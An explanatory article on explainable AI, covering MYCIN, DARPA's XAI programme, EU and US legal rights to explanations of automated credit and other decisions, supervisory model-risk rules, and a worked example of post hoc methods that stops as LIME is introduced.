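# Explainable AI and whether it can give regulators what they ask for

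## What explainable AI is and how the programme began

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who use those systems, oversee them or are affected by their decisions. A loan officer may want to know why a model scored an applicant as a bad risk, while a bank supervisor may want to know whether anyone at the bank understands the model. Laws in Europe and North America now require explanations of some automated decisions, and researchers disagree about whether the field's methods can supply them. The field's best-known project was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense.

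### Written rules and learned models

The conclusions of a program made of written rules are fairly easy to explain. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, using several hundred rules from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of these rules in both computer code and English. The rule is that if an organism is gram-negative (as shown by a laboratory dye test) and round, it belongs to the genus Neisseria, with a certainty of 0.8. A person wrote that rule and every condition in it has a name, so a doctor who doubts the conclusion can check the conditions one at a time.

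The rules of a learned model come from training rather than from a programmer. Developers choose a general form of equation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a training procedure on past cases with known answers. The procedure changes the parameters little by little until the model's outputs fit those answers. Whether a person can follow the resulting formula depends on its form.

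Some learned formulas are easy to understand. A points score for credit might add 20 points for a steady income and subtract 15 for each missed payment, regardless of the applicant. Formulas are harder to understand when inputs interact. For example, high debt might count against an applicant only when income is low, unless the applicant has held the same job for ten years. Debt then no longer has a single effect that could be written as a fixed number of points. With 20 inputs, 190 pairs might interact, and there are more than a million possible combinations if larger groups are included.

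Deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent AI, consist almost entirely of such interactions. A network is a stack of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a non-linear function. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) describes an image recogniser in which units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, later units to more complex structures, and the last ones to abstract concepts. Researchers can sometimes match a unit to a recognisable object, such as a wheel or a set of handlebars. But a single parameter rarely means anything alone, because its effect on the output depends on thousands of others and on the image.

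Scale makes this worse. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) compare the size of a language model with what people can take in, in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while people can take in about seven rules or nodes at once, according to one line of psychological research.

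A model is usually called a black box when no person can follow its path from input to output. This may be because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosure ends the secrecy but does very little to make a complex model easier to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a large language model's future behaviour remains hard to assess even when its developer has published every parameter.

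### Explainability, interpretability and the kinds of explanation

Official bodies use "explainability" and "interpretability", the two main terms in the discussion, in conflicting ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can learn why a model produced a given output, and interpretability as the extent to which a person can follow how the model itself works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses these definitions. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, explainability concerns a system's mechanisms and answers "how", while interpretability concerns what an output means to its user and answers "why".

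A bank that has to make a model "interpretable" in the Institute's sense may need to replace it with a simpler one, while in NIST's sense a clear description of why the system made a particular prediction will often be enough. The Institute's usage has the advantage of separating a reason for the output from a model that someone can follow, either of which a regulator could demand. Anyone who can follow a model can explain its outputs, but people also offer explanations for the outputs of models that nobody can follow. Models can be explained and followed to varying degrees, so a supervisor will often conclude that a model meets the requirement to some extent.

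There are two ways to get an explanation. One is to build an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. In a short decision tree, an applicant's answers to yes-or-no questions determine a path through the tree, and that path is the explanation. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, so an analyst can plot the curves and see what each input contributed. The other way is post hoc explanation, in which a separate method examines a finished model and produces an account of its output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, the methods named most often in regulatory documents, are all post hoc.

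A decision tree is its own explanation, but a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can describe it wrongly. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes the model, and much of the argument about explainable AI is about how faithful post hoc explanations are.

Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for example that missed payments affect its decisions across all applicants more than any other input. A local explanation covers one output, for example that the model refused an applicant because of a large existing loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers. Neither type can replace the other, because an input that hardly matters on average can still decide a particular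 case.

### Explanation in expert systems

Expert systems such as MYCIN already had explanation features. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the project's history, MYCIN's began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who was developing the program, added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned the command into two, WHY and HOW.

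Every rule was built from a library of 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English. It also kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each one. Scott and colleagues reproduce a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists three facts already established and the rule that links them to the conclusion. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up to the next goal, which is to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see the evidence for a particular fact. When the doctor asks how the program established the gram stain, it replies "You said so", meaning that the doctor had supplied the result.

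These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they came from the same rules that had produced the advice. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

The explanations given by early expert systems turned out to be much less useful than their designers had hoped. William Clancey, who had worked on them, tried to reuse MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the program could cite a rule but not justify it. His example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program didn't contain that reason. Sometimes there was no medical reason, and the program often considered one hypothesis before another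 only because someone had entered its rules earlier. Swartout's 1981 MIT thesis, *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, made the general point that a translated trace shows a user what a program did but cannot show why that was reasonable.

An explanation can describe a program accurately and still leave out what the person asking wanted to know. For example, a lender may accurately report which inputs led to a refusal without telling the applicant why those inputs should count. Human experts don't always do better. Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why the rules they believed in and followed were correct.

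### DARPA's programme

Expert systems lost ground for other reasons. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened its programme, they cost too much to build and broke down when faced with real-world complexity. Learned models worked better but were harder to explain, so the problem of explainability was partly a result of AI's success. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), who managed the programme, date its conception to 2015 in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The call went out in August 2016, research began in May 2017, and the programme ended in 2021.

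DARPA's programme aimed to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because a user who trusts a system more after every explanation, including the bad ones, is worse off. Gunning's briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), lists the questions a user might ask a system: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. DARPA had two kinds of user in mind, intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue and operators deciding whether to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

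Both work with the system and can get to know it over time. Later in the programme, another of its managers, Turek, also listed developers, policymakers and regulators among the people who need explanations, in slides from July 2021 titled *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The list has no category for the person a decision concerns, such as a refused borrower, who may see only one output and cannot try the model on other cases.

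The work had three strands: explainable models, explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams worked on the first two together, because DARPA wanted each model to come with a way to present its explanations. Gunning told applicants to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team.

DARPA suggested three strategies for the models. "Interpretable models" meant learning more structured or causal models from the start, such as short lists of rules. "Model induction" meant treating any model as a black box and experimenting with its inputs and outputs to infer a simpler approximation. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, or training a second network to produce the explanations. Gunning's example of such an explanation is a caption stating that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white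 with a red spot on its crown. The caption is easy to understand and true of the bird, but it does not show whether the classifier relied on the red spot. The call allowed for explanation networks that never identify the original network's features, and even mentioned techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

A chart that accompanied these strategies has remained in use longer than most of the programme's other material. It plots learning techniques by performance and explainability, with deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees at the opposite end. The programme aimed to make the whole set more explainable without losing much performance. The chart is labelled "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and reports no measurements. DARPA nevertheless wrote in 2016 that there "is an inherent tension" between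 accuracy and explainability. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that there "seems to be" one. Critics have since used data to dispute the trade-off.

The interface strand covered how a system presents its reasons, whether in pictures, sentences, examples or a dialogue in which the user can ask further questions. Raytheon BBN's team, for instance, combined written statements, highlighted parts of an image, similar past cases and arguments against the alternatives. A separate team under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition took on the psychology strand. It was to review what psychologists know about explanation and turn it into measures that the other teams could use. One of its members was William Clancey, who had found MYCIN's explanations inadequate some 35 years earlier, as he records in *Explainable Artificial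 Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

### How DARPA planned to test explanations

Gunning and his colleagues held that the value of an explanation depended on what people did with it, so it had to be measured in experiments with human users and could not be measured automatically. In the first phase, lasting 18 months, each team would test its system on problems of its own choosing. In the second, lasting 30 months, the original plan was for all teams to work on common problems from a government evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory. Gunning and Aha describe the second phase more loosely, saying that both the developers and the evaluator would select problems, which would make it harder to rank the eleven approaches.

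The experiments compared four conditions. Users worked with the system without explanations, with full explanations, with partial ones, and with a conventional system that could not explain itself. The partial condition helps to show which feature of an explanation does the work, and the conventional system shows whether explainability has cost any performance. The evaluators then looked at several outcomes:

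| What they measured | How |
|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | Comparison with criteria from the psychology team |
| Satisfaction | Users' own ratings of completeness, usefulness and accuracy |
| Mental model | Whether users understood the system and could predict its behaviour in new situations |
| Task performance | Whether users did better at the job the system supports |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users knew when to rely on the system and when not to |

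This plan was demanding for a field in which developers had often judged explanations by eye. Still, none of the measures tests faithfulness directly. The mental model measure comes closest, because users given a badly wrong explanation of a model should make bad predictions about it. Accuracy appears under satisfaction, where users rate it, but they can't judge it well if they can't see inside the model.

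### What the user studies found

By the end, the programme's studies had involved about 12,700 participants. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks online. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Turek summarises the lessons in a few lines, without effect sizes, and attributes them to an evaluation report from May 2019, so the lessons are best read as the managers' overall judgement.

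The clearest finding was that users prefer a system that explains its decisions to one that gives only decisions. This is also the least informative finding for a regulator, because people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. If this holds more widely, it is good for oversight, since an overseer's main job is to catch errors.

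Individual projects had more concrete results. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its reading of chest images for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by showing similar examples from its training. Radiologists in a user study could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. This was a success by the programme's own standard, because the doctors had formed a good mental model of the algorithm. But that standard can be very different from the clinical question of whether the patient's lung has collapsed.

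Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation technique to improve a classifier. Their method, Guided Zoom, checks whether the part of an image that led to a prediction resembles the evidence for that class in the training data, and corrects the prediction if it does not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. A team at Carnegie Mellon University worked on "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes errors. As of September 2020, a person using the team's explanation tool was better at finding poisoned classifiers than automated systems alone. In both projects, the explanations were for people who were building or checking a model and had full access to it and time to experiment.

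Berkeley researchers working on self-driving cars went beyond explanation by letting users advise the system through written rules, which changed how the car drove. This improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone had.

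## What regulators ask for when they ask for an explanation

Rules on explanation serve three kinds of recipient. A person affected by a decision needs a short reason in plain language, often so they can object. An operator, such as a hospital or an employer that has bought a system, needs to know how to read its outputs and when to doubt them. A supervisor needs documents and test results showing whether a firm understands and controls its model. An explanation that satisfies one recipient can be useless to another. For example, a technical file that satisfies a bank supervisor might mean nothing to a refused borrower.

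### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

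Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create rights on their own, and this led to an academic dispute before the law started to apply.

Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation, and that this would be a serious problem for users of complex models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that only a non-binding recital mentioned it, and they read Article 15 as a right to general information about how a system works, not to the reasons for a particular decision. Selbst and Powles disagreed later that year. They argued that information about the logic of a decision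 is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use their other rights, such as the right to contest, and that the binding text therefore already contained a right to explanation, though it did not use that term.

A company can write one general description of its system and send it to everyone who asks, but to explain individual decisions it needs a method that works case by case. For a complex model, this is usually a post hoc method.

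### Credit scores before the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first had to determine who makes the decision when a credit agency calculates a score and a lender acts on it. In *SCHUFA Holding*, decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and treated the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. On that view, the applicant would have had a right to an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score was calculated.

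According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, the court held that Article 22 covers the automated calculation of a score about someone's ability to pay if a third party's choice to enter into, carry out or end a contract depends decisively on that score. The agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to its customer. Agencies are also better placed to explain a score than the lenders who buy it.

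The dispute behind the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a contract for 10 euros a month to a woman known in the case as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

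The agency had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK then asked a Vienna court to order enforcement. By then there were clear signs that the information was false as well as insufficient. The score she had received showed very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had found her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

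The Vienna court asked an expert what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert wanted the agency to disclose:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

CK was also to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate. These demands are much easier to meet with a points score than with a deep neural network.

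The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in their case. They can require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The court reasoned from the purpose of the right, much as Selbst and Powles had done. People need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can comment on it or contest it, so the right to contest would not fully protect them without an explanation.

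The court also held that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. Part of the expert's list is therefore not enough by itself, although the court did not say that the formula must always stay secret. Complexity does not excuse the company from explaining, and the person must at least be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision.

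For profiling like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two more years". The suggestion helps companies with complex models, since they can produce such a statement without making the whole model readable. But the court left it to the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in her case. The statement also describes only one change that would have altered the outcome, so an explanation about her address may not tell a person whether the agency treated her sex as a risk factor.

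The words "actually applied" matter most for machine learning because they mean that an explanation must be faithful to the process as well as easy to understand. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one used against her. A company can explain a short points score faithfully and clearly by listing the points, but a concise account of a complex model will nearly always leave something out. The judgment does not specify how much inaccuracy a court should tolerate for the sake of brevity.

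It also limits CK's ability to check the explanation. She has a separate right to see her personal data and correct errors, but the court did not adopt the expert's proposal for a list of comparable scores. She might not notice an explanation that was wrong in a less obvious way than this one.

The court was more definite about trade secrets. It held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret.

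### Lenders and users of high-risk AI

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives rights to consumers when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. Under Article 18(8), they can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their point of view and ask for a review. They don't need to prove that the decision was fully automated, which was often the difficulty under the GDPR.

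The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes beyond credit. Its Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for marking students' work, choosing job applicants, assessing claims to public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance and prioritising emergency calls. Systems for detecting financial fraud are not on it, and Article 86 excludes safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

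According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online version of the text, the person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations even if another company built the system.

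A bank might satisfy such a request by saying that a model scored the application, that a loan officer saw the score and could override it, and that low income and a recent default were the main reasons for refusal. It would not have to explain how the model works. This requires less than the GDPR's "procedure and principles", but it covers what people did with the model's output, which a description of the model alone would omit.

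The European Parliament added Article 86 late in the negotiations, and neither the Commission's draft nor the member states' position had contained it. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that the drafters deliberately made it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. Many lawyers had thought Article 22 did not apply once a human genuinely reviewed the case, even if that person tended to defer to the machine. The *SCHUFA* ruling extended Article 22 to decisive scores, which removed much of the need for a separate right. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must still add something and should cover any use of a system that could substantially influence the result. They acknowledge that the recital is narrower, because it refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

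They also address a possible loophole. The Act exempts some systems in Annex III areas if those systems do not materially influence decisions. In their view, a system that qualifies for this exemption at the provider's level falls outside Article 86. But an organisation that uses a high-risk system can't avoid Article 86 by claiming that it used the system only for something minor, because it could then deny people the right whenever it liked.

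Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, concludes that the GDPR's right to an explanation takes precedence where both could apply. It also argues that courts should read "meaningful" in the AI Act as the Court of Justice read it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the AI Act and the GDPR both use the word and aim to let people exercise other rights.

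That argument is fairly persuasive, but BEUC takes it further. It wants explanations to help consumers spot breaches of the AI Act itself, such as poor human oversight, biased data or missing validation, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. The text of Article 86 gives less support for this, because information about training data and validation is hard to fit under "the main elements of the decision taken". BEUC itself asks for official guidelines to make the link clear.

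### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry gave that date for Article 86 (Sozialministerium, 2025). A week before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force. It postponed many duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the requirements for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027, while the general starting date stayed the same.

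The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. Two features of the amended Act make this less certain.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so the delay does not affect it.

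Article 86 may also not apply to some older systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this exemption includes Article 86, so a lender with a scoring system from 2025 might owe no explanation under that article for years. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the exemption more narrowly, as one from the postponed high-risk requirements. On that reading, Article 86 would still apply to older systems.

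Article 86 probably already applies formally, but companies seem to have serious arguments for refusing requests before December 2027. People may also not know they have this right, because the duty to tell them that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is in Article 26(11), which belongs to the postponed Section 3. For now, the GDPR is a much safer basis for a request where it applies.

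### Adverse action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes "adverse action" against an applicant must give them a statement of specific reasons. Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement must give the principal reasons, and a lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

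The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau held that the requirements are the same whatever technology a lender uses, so a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, even if the lender doesn't understand its own model. In a footnote, the bureau added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

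The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. This removed its official statement on black-box models but did not change the statute or Regulation B, which the circular had only interpreted. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B did not include changes to the notice requirements. A lender can now argue more freely about what counts as an accurate reason from a complex model, but it would still have to overcome the official commentary to the regulation, which the bureau quoted at length.

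The commentary says that the reasons must relate to and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of reasons, but ticking the closest item is not enough if it isn't the actual reason.

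However, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The lender's notice can cite a factor without justifying it, much as MYCIN could cite its rules without justifying them. For example, the lender can list "age of automobile" without stating how old is too old or what would have to change for it to approve the loan.

The US notice therefore needs less content than an explanation under EU law after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But it comes automatically or after a simple request, and US law requires accuracy at least as explicitly. Feature attribution fits the US format well, because a lender can rank the inputs by their share in the score and report the top few. It is harder to say whether that ranking is accurate enough to satisfy the law, because different methods can rank the same inputs differently.

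The notice also has several purposes. Congress wanted it to discourage discrimination by making lenders give reasons, to teach consumers how to improve their credit, and to let them correct mistakes in the lender's information. A correct list of factors serves the last purpose quite well. It is less useful for discouraging discrimination, because the applicant can't see how the lender treated others, and for teaching consumers to improve their credit, because they may not learn how much a factor would have to improve.

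A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The factors behind a credit score are not necessarily the reasons for a refusal, and disclosing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### What the operator needs

Unlike the people an AI system judges, the people who use it at work must decide whether to follow its output, as a recruiter does every day with a ranked list of candidates. Article 13 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and the circumstances that could lead to risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe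 the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

Article 14, on human oversight, also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These articles do not require an inherently interpretable model or name an explanation method. A provider could probably satisfy much of Article 13 with good documentation of when the system fails. The recruiter may find it more useful to know that a ranking is unreliable for people with career breaks than to see a breakdown of each candidate's score.

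Because Article 13 includes the phrase "where applicable", it does not plainly oblige providers to add an explanation capability to a system that lacks one. The provider still has to show that deployers can interpret the output. How strict this requirement is will depend largely on standards that were not ready in time.

Both articles are in Section 2 of Chapter III, so they start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 and to systems that are part of products under other EU safety laws on 2 August 2028. If Article 86 already applies, the delay means a deployer would have to explain its decisions to the people affected before its supplier had any duty under Article 13 to provide the information needed for an explanation.

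Many organisations use models they did not build. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it relied on third-party models. A supplier may refuse to disclose how a model works or how it was trained, leaving the firm without an explanation to give the regulator.

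### What the supervisor needs

Most of financial supervisors' rules for models are older than the current interest in explainable AI. Supervisors call this field model risk management. A firm must document its models, have people who did not build them validate them, and monitor them in use, so that a bad model does not cause it to lose money or misjudge its risks. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a black box poorly understood by a bank's own staff gives no confidence in the credit ratings it produces.

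Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The oldest of them, from the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, dates from 2011. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly, but many of their ordinary requirements are difficult to meet without it:

- Senior managers must understand a model well enough to challenge it.
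- The documentation must set out its theory, assumptions, logic and limits.
- Independent validators must judge whether it is conceptually sound.
- Staff who use it should be able to question its assumptions when the results look wrong.

Evidence that the firm can do these things would satisfy a supervisor. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, looks at what drives an application's results and how it behaves under different conditions, and it looks more closely when a firm has to justify decisions to clients, investors or others. This is quite different from asking why the model refused one borrower. A validator can vary the inputs, compare the model with a simpler one and look for results that make no economic sense without following every calculation.

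Requiring results to make economic sense can also lead to bad decisions. Rules for banks' own credit-risk models require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch supervisors have pointed out that an AI model's unintuitive result may be a better estimate than a traditional model's. A supervisor who applied the rule strictly would then reject the more accurate model, while a lenient one might accept an error because the model had usually been right.

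The guidelines also ask firms to rate their models by risk and apply stricter checks to the riskier ones. Complexity raises the rating, and the UK regulator counts lack of explainability as a source of complexity. The models that are hardest to explain therefore face the strongest demands for explanation. Supervisors differ most on models bought from outside. The US guidance lets banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and Japan's lets them validate with the best information available. The United Arab Emirates is much stricter and says a firm must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it.

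Canada has one of the most explicit rules. In its 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand a model. The final guideline, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI and machine-learning models and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions.

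A July 2025 paper from the international association of insurance supervisors gives insurers several ways to respond when a model is hard to explain. An insurer could restrict itself to simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. It could deploy a complex model with a tool such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising the tool's limits. If it still can't reach the desired level of explainability, it should add and document other controls, such as human oversight and better data management.

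The limits of such tools are the reason why Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not think that firms can simply attach one to a black box. They list five:

| Limitation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not represent how the model reached its output |
| Instability | A small change in the input produces a very different explanation |
| Failure to generalise | An explanation that holds for some cases does not hold for a wider population |
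| No ground truth | There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete |
| Misleading interpretation | A false explanation looks plausible |

The lack of a ground truth is a particular problem for supervisors because a firm can choose the method that gives the most convenient answer, and an examiner has no accepted measure for rejecting it. Using several methods, as the paper suggests, may help reveal disagreement between them, but it does not show which one is right.

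Its main proposal is to let supervisors trade some explainability for performance. Firms would set standards of explainability for each use, with higher ones where errors are costly or where customers need reasons. They would have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model fell somewhat short of the standard but performed "unambiguously and significantly better", a supervisor could allow it on certain conditions. These include:

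- frequent tests of whether its outputs are stable and repeatable, including tests by outsiders;
- continuous monitoring, and stronger data governance and human oversight;
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly when flaws appear.

The paper takes a more cautious position on models that determine regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. A bank has an interest in using a model that lets it hold less. The paper suggests allowing complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement.

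This compromise is reasonable for a supervisor, whose main concern is whether the model will harm the firm or its customers. Tests and limits can partly address that concern even when an explanation can't. But a supervisor's waiver would not release a lender from its duties to applicants. Even with an excellent model, full test records and a circuit breaker, a US bank would still have to give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the decision, and a European bank would still have to explain the procedure it actually applied.

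## How the main explanation methods work

A lender that must give applicants reasons but uses a model nobody can follow has to get those reasons from a post hoc method. In most such methods, a program changes the inputs, runs the model again and records how the output changes. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this as analysing a model's sensitivity to changes in its input. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all work this way and need little or no access to the model's internals. Saliency maps, which researchers developed for images, calculate the sensitivity from the network's equations.

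Whoever runs a method has to choose what to compare the case with, and the explanation depends on that choice. A small made-up example shows how much the explanation can change.

### A refused applicant

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €20,000 scores 20. The average applicant earns €30,000 and owes €10,000. The lender can run the model on all four combinations of these values:

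| | Average debt | Applicant's debt |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 50 | 30 |
| Applicant's income | 60 | 20 |

The applicant's higher income adds 10 points if debt is average and subtracts 10 points if debt is high. A model could learn this pattern if high earners with large debts had often defaulted in the training data. A simple points score could not, because it gives income the same effect at every level of debt.

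Some methods also need scores for values in between. One formula that fits the table is:

score = 50 + 10a − 20b − 20ab

Here a is how far income is above average and b is how far debt is above average, both in units of €10,000. The applicant has a = 1 and b = 1, which gives 50 + 10 − 20 − 20 = 20.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to find a simple formula that behaves like the model in the neighbourhood of one case. It works in four steps:

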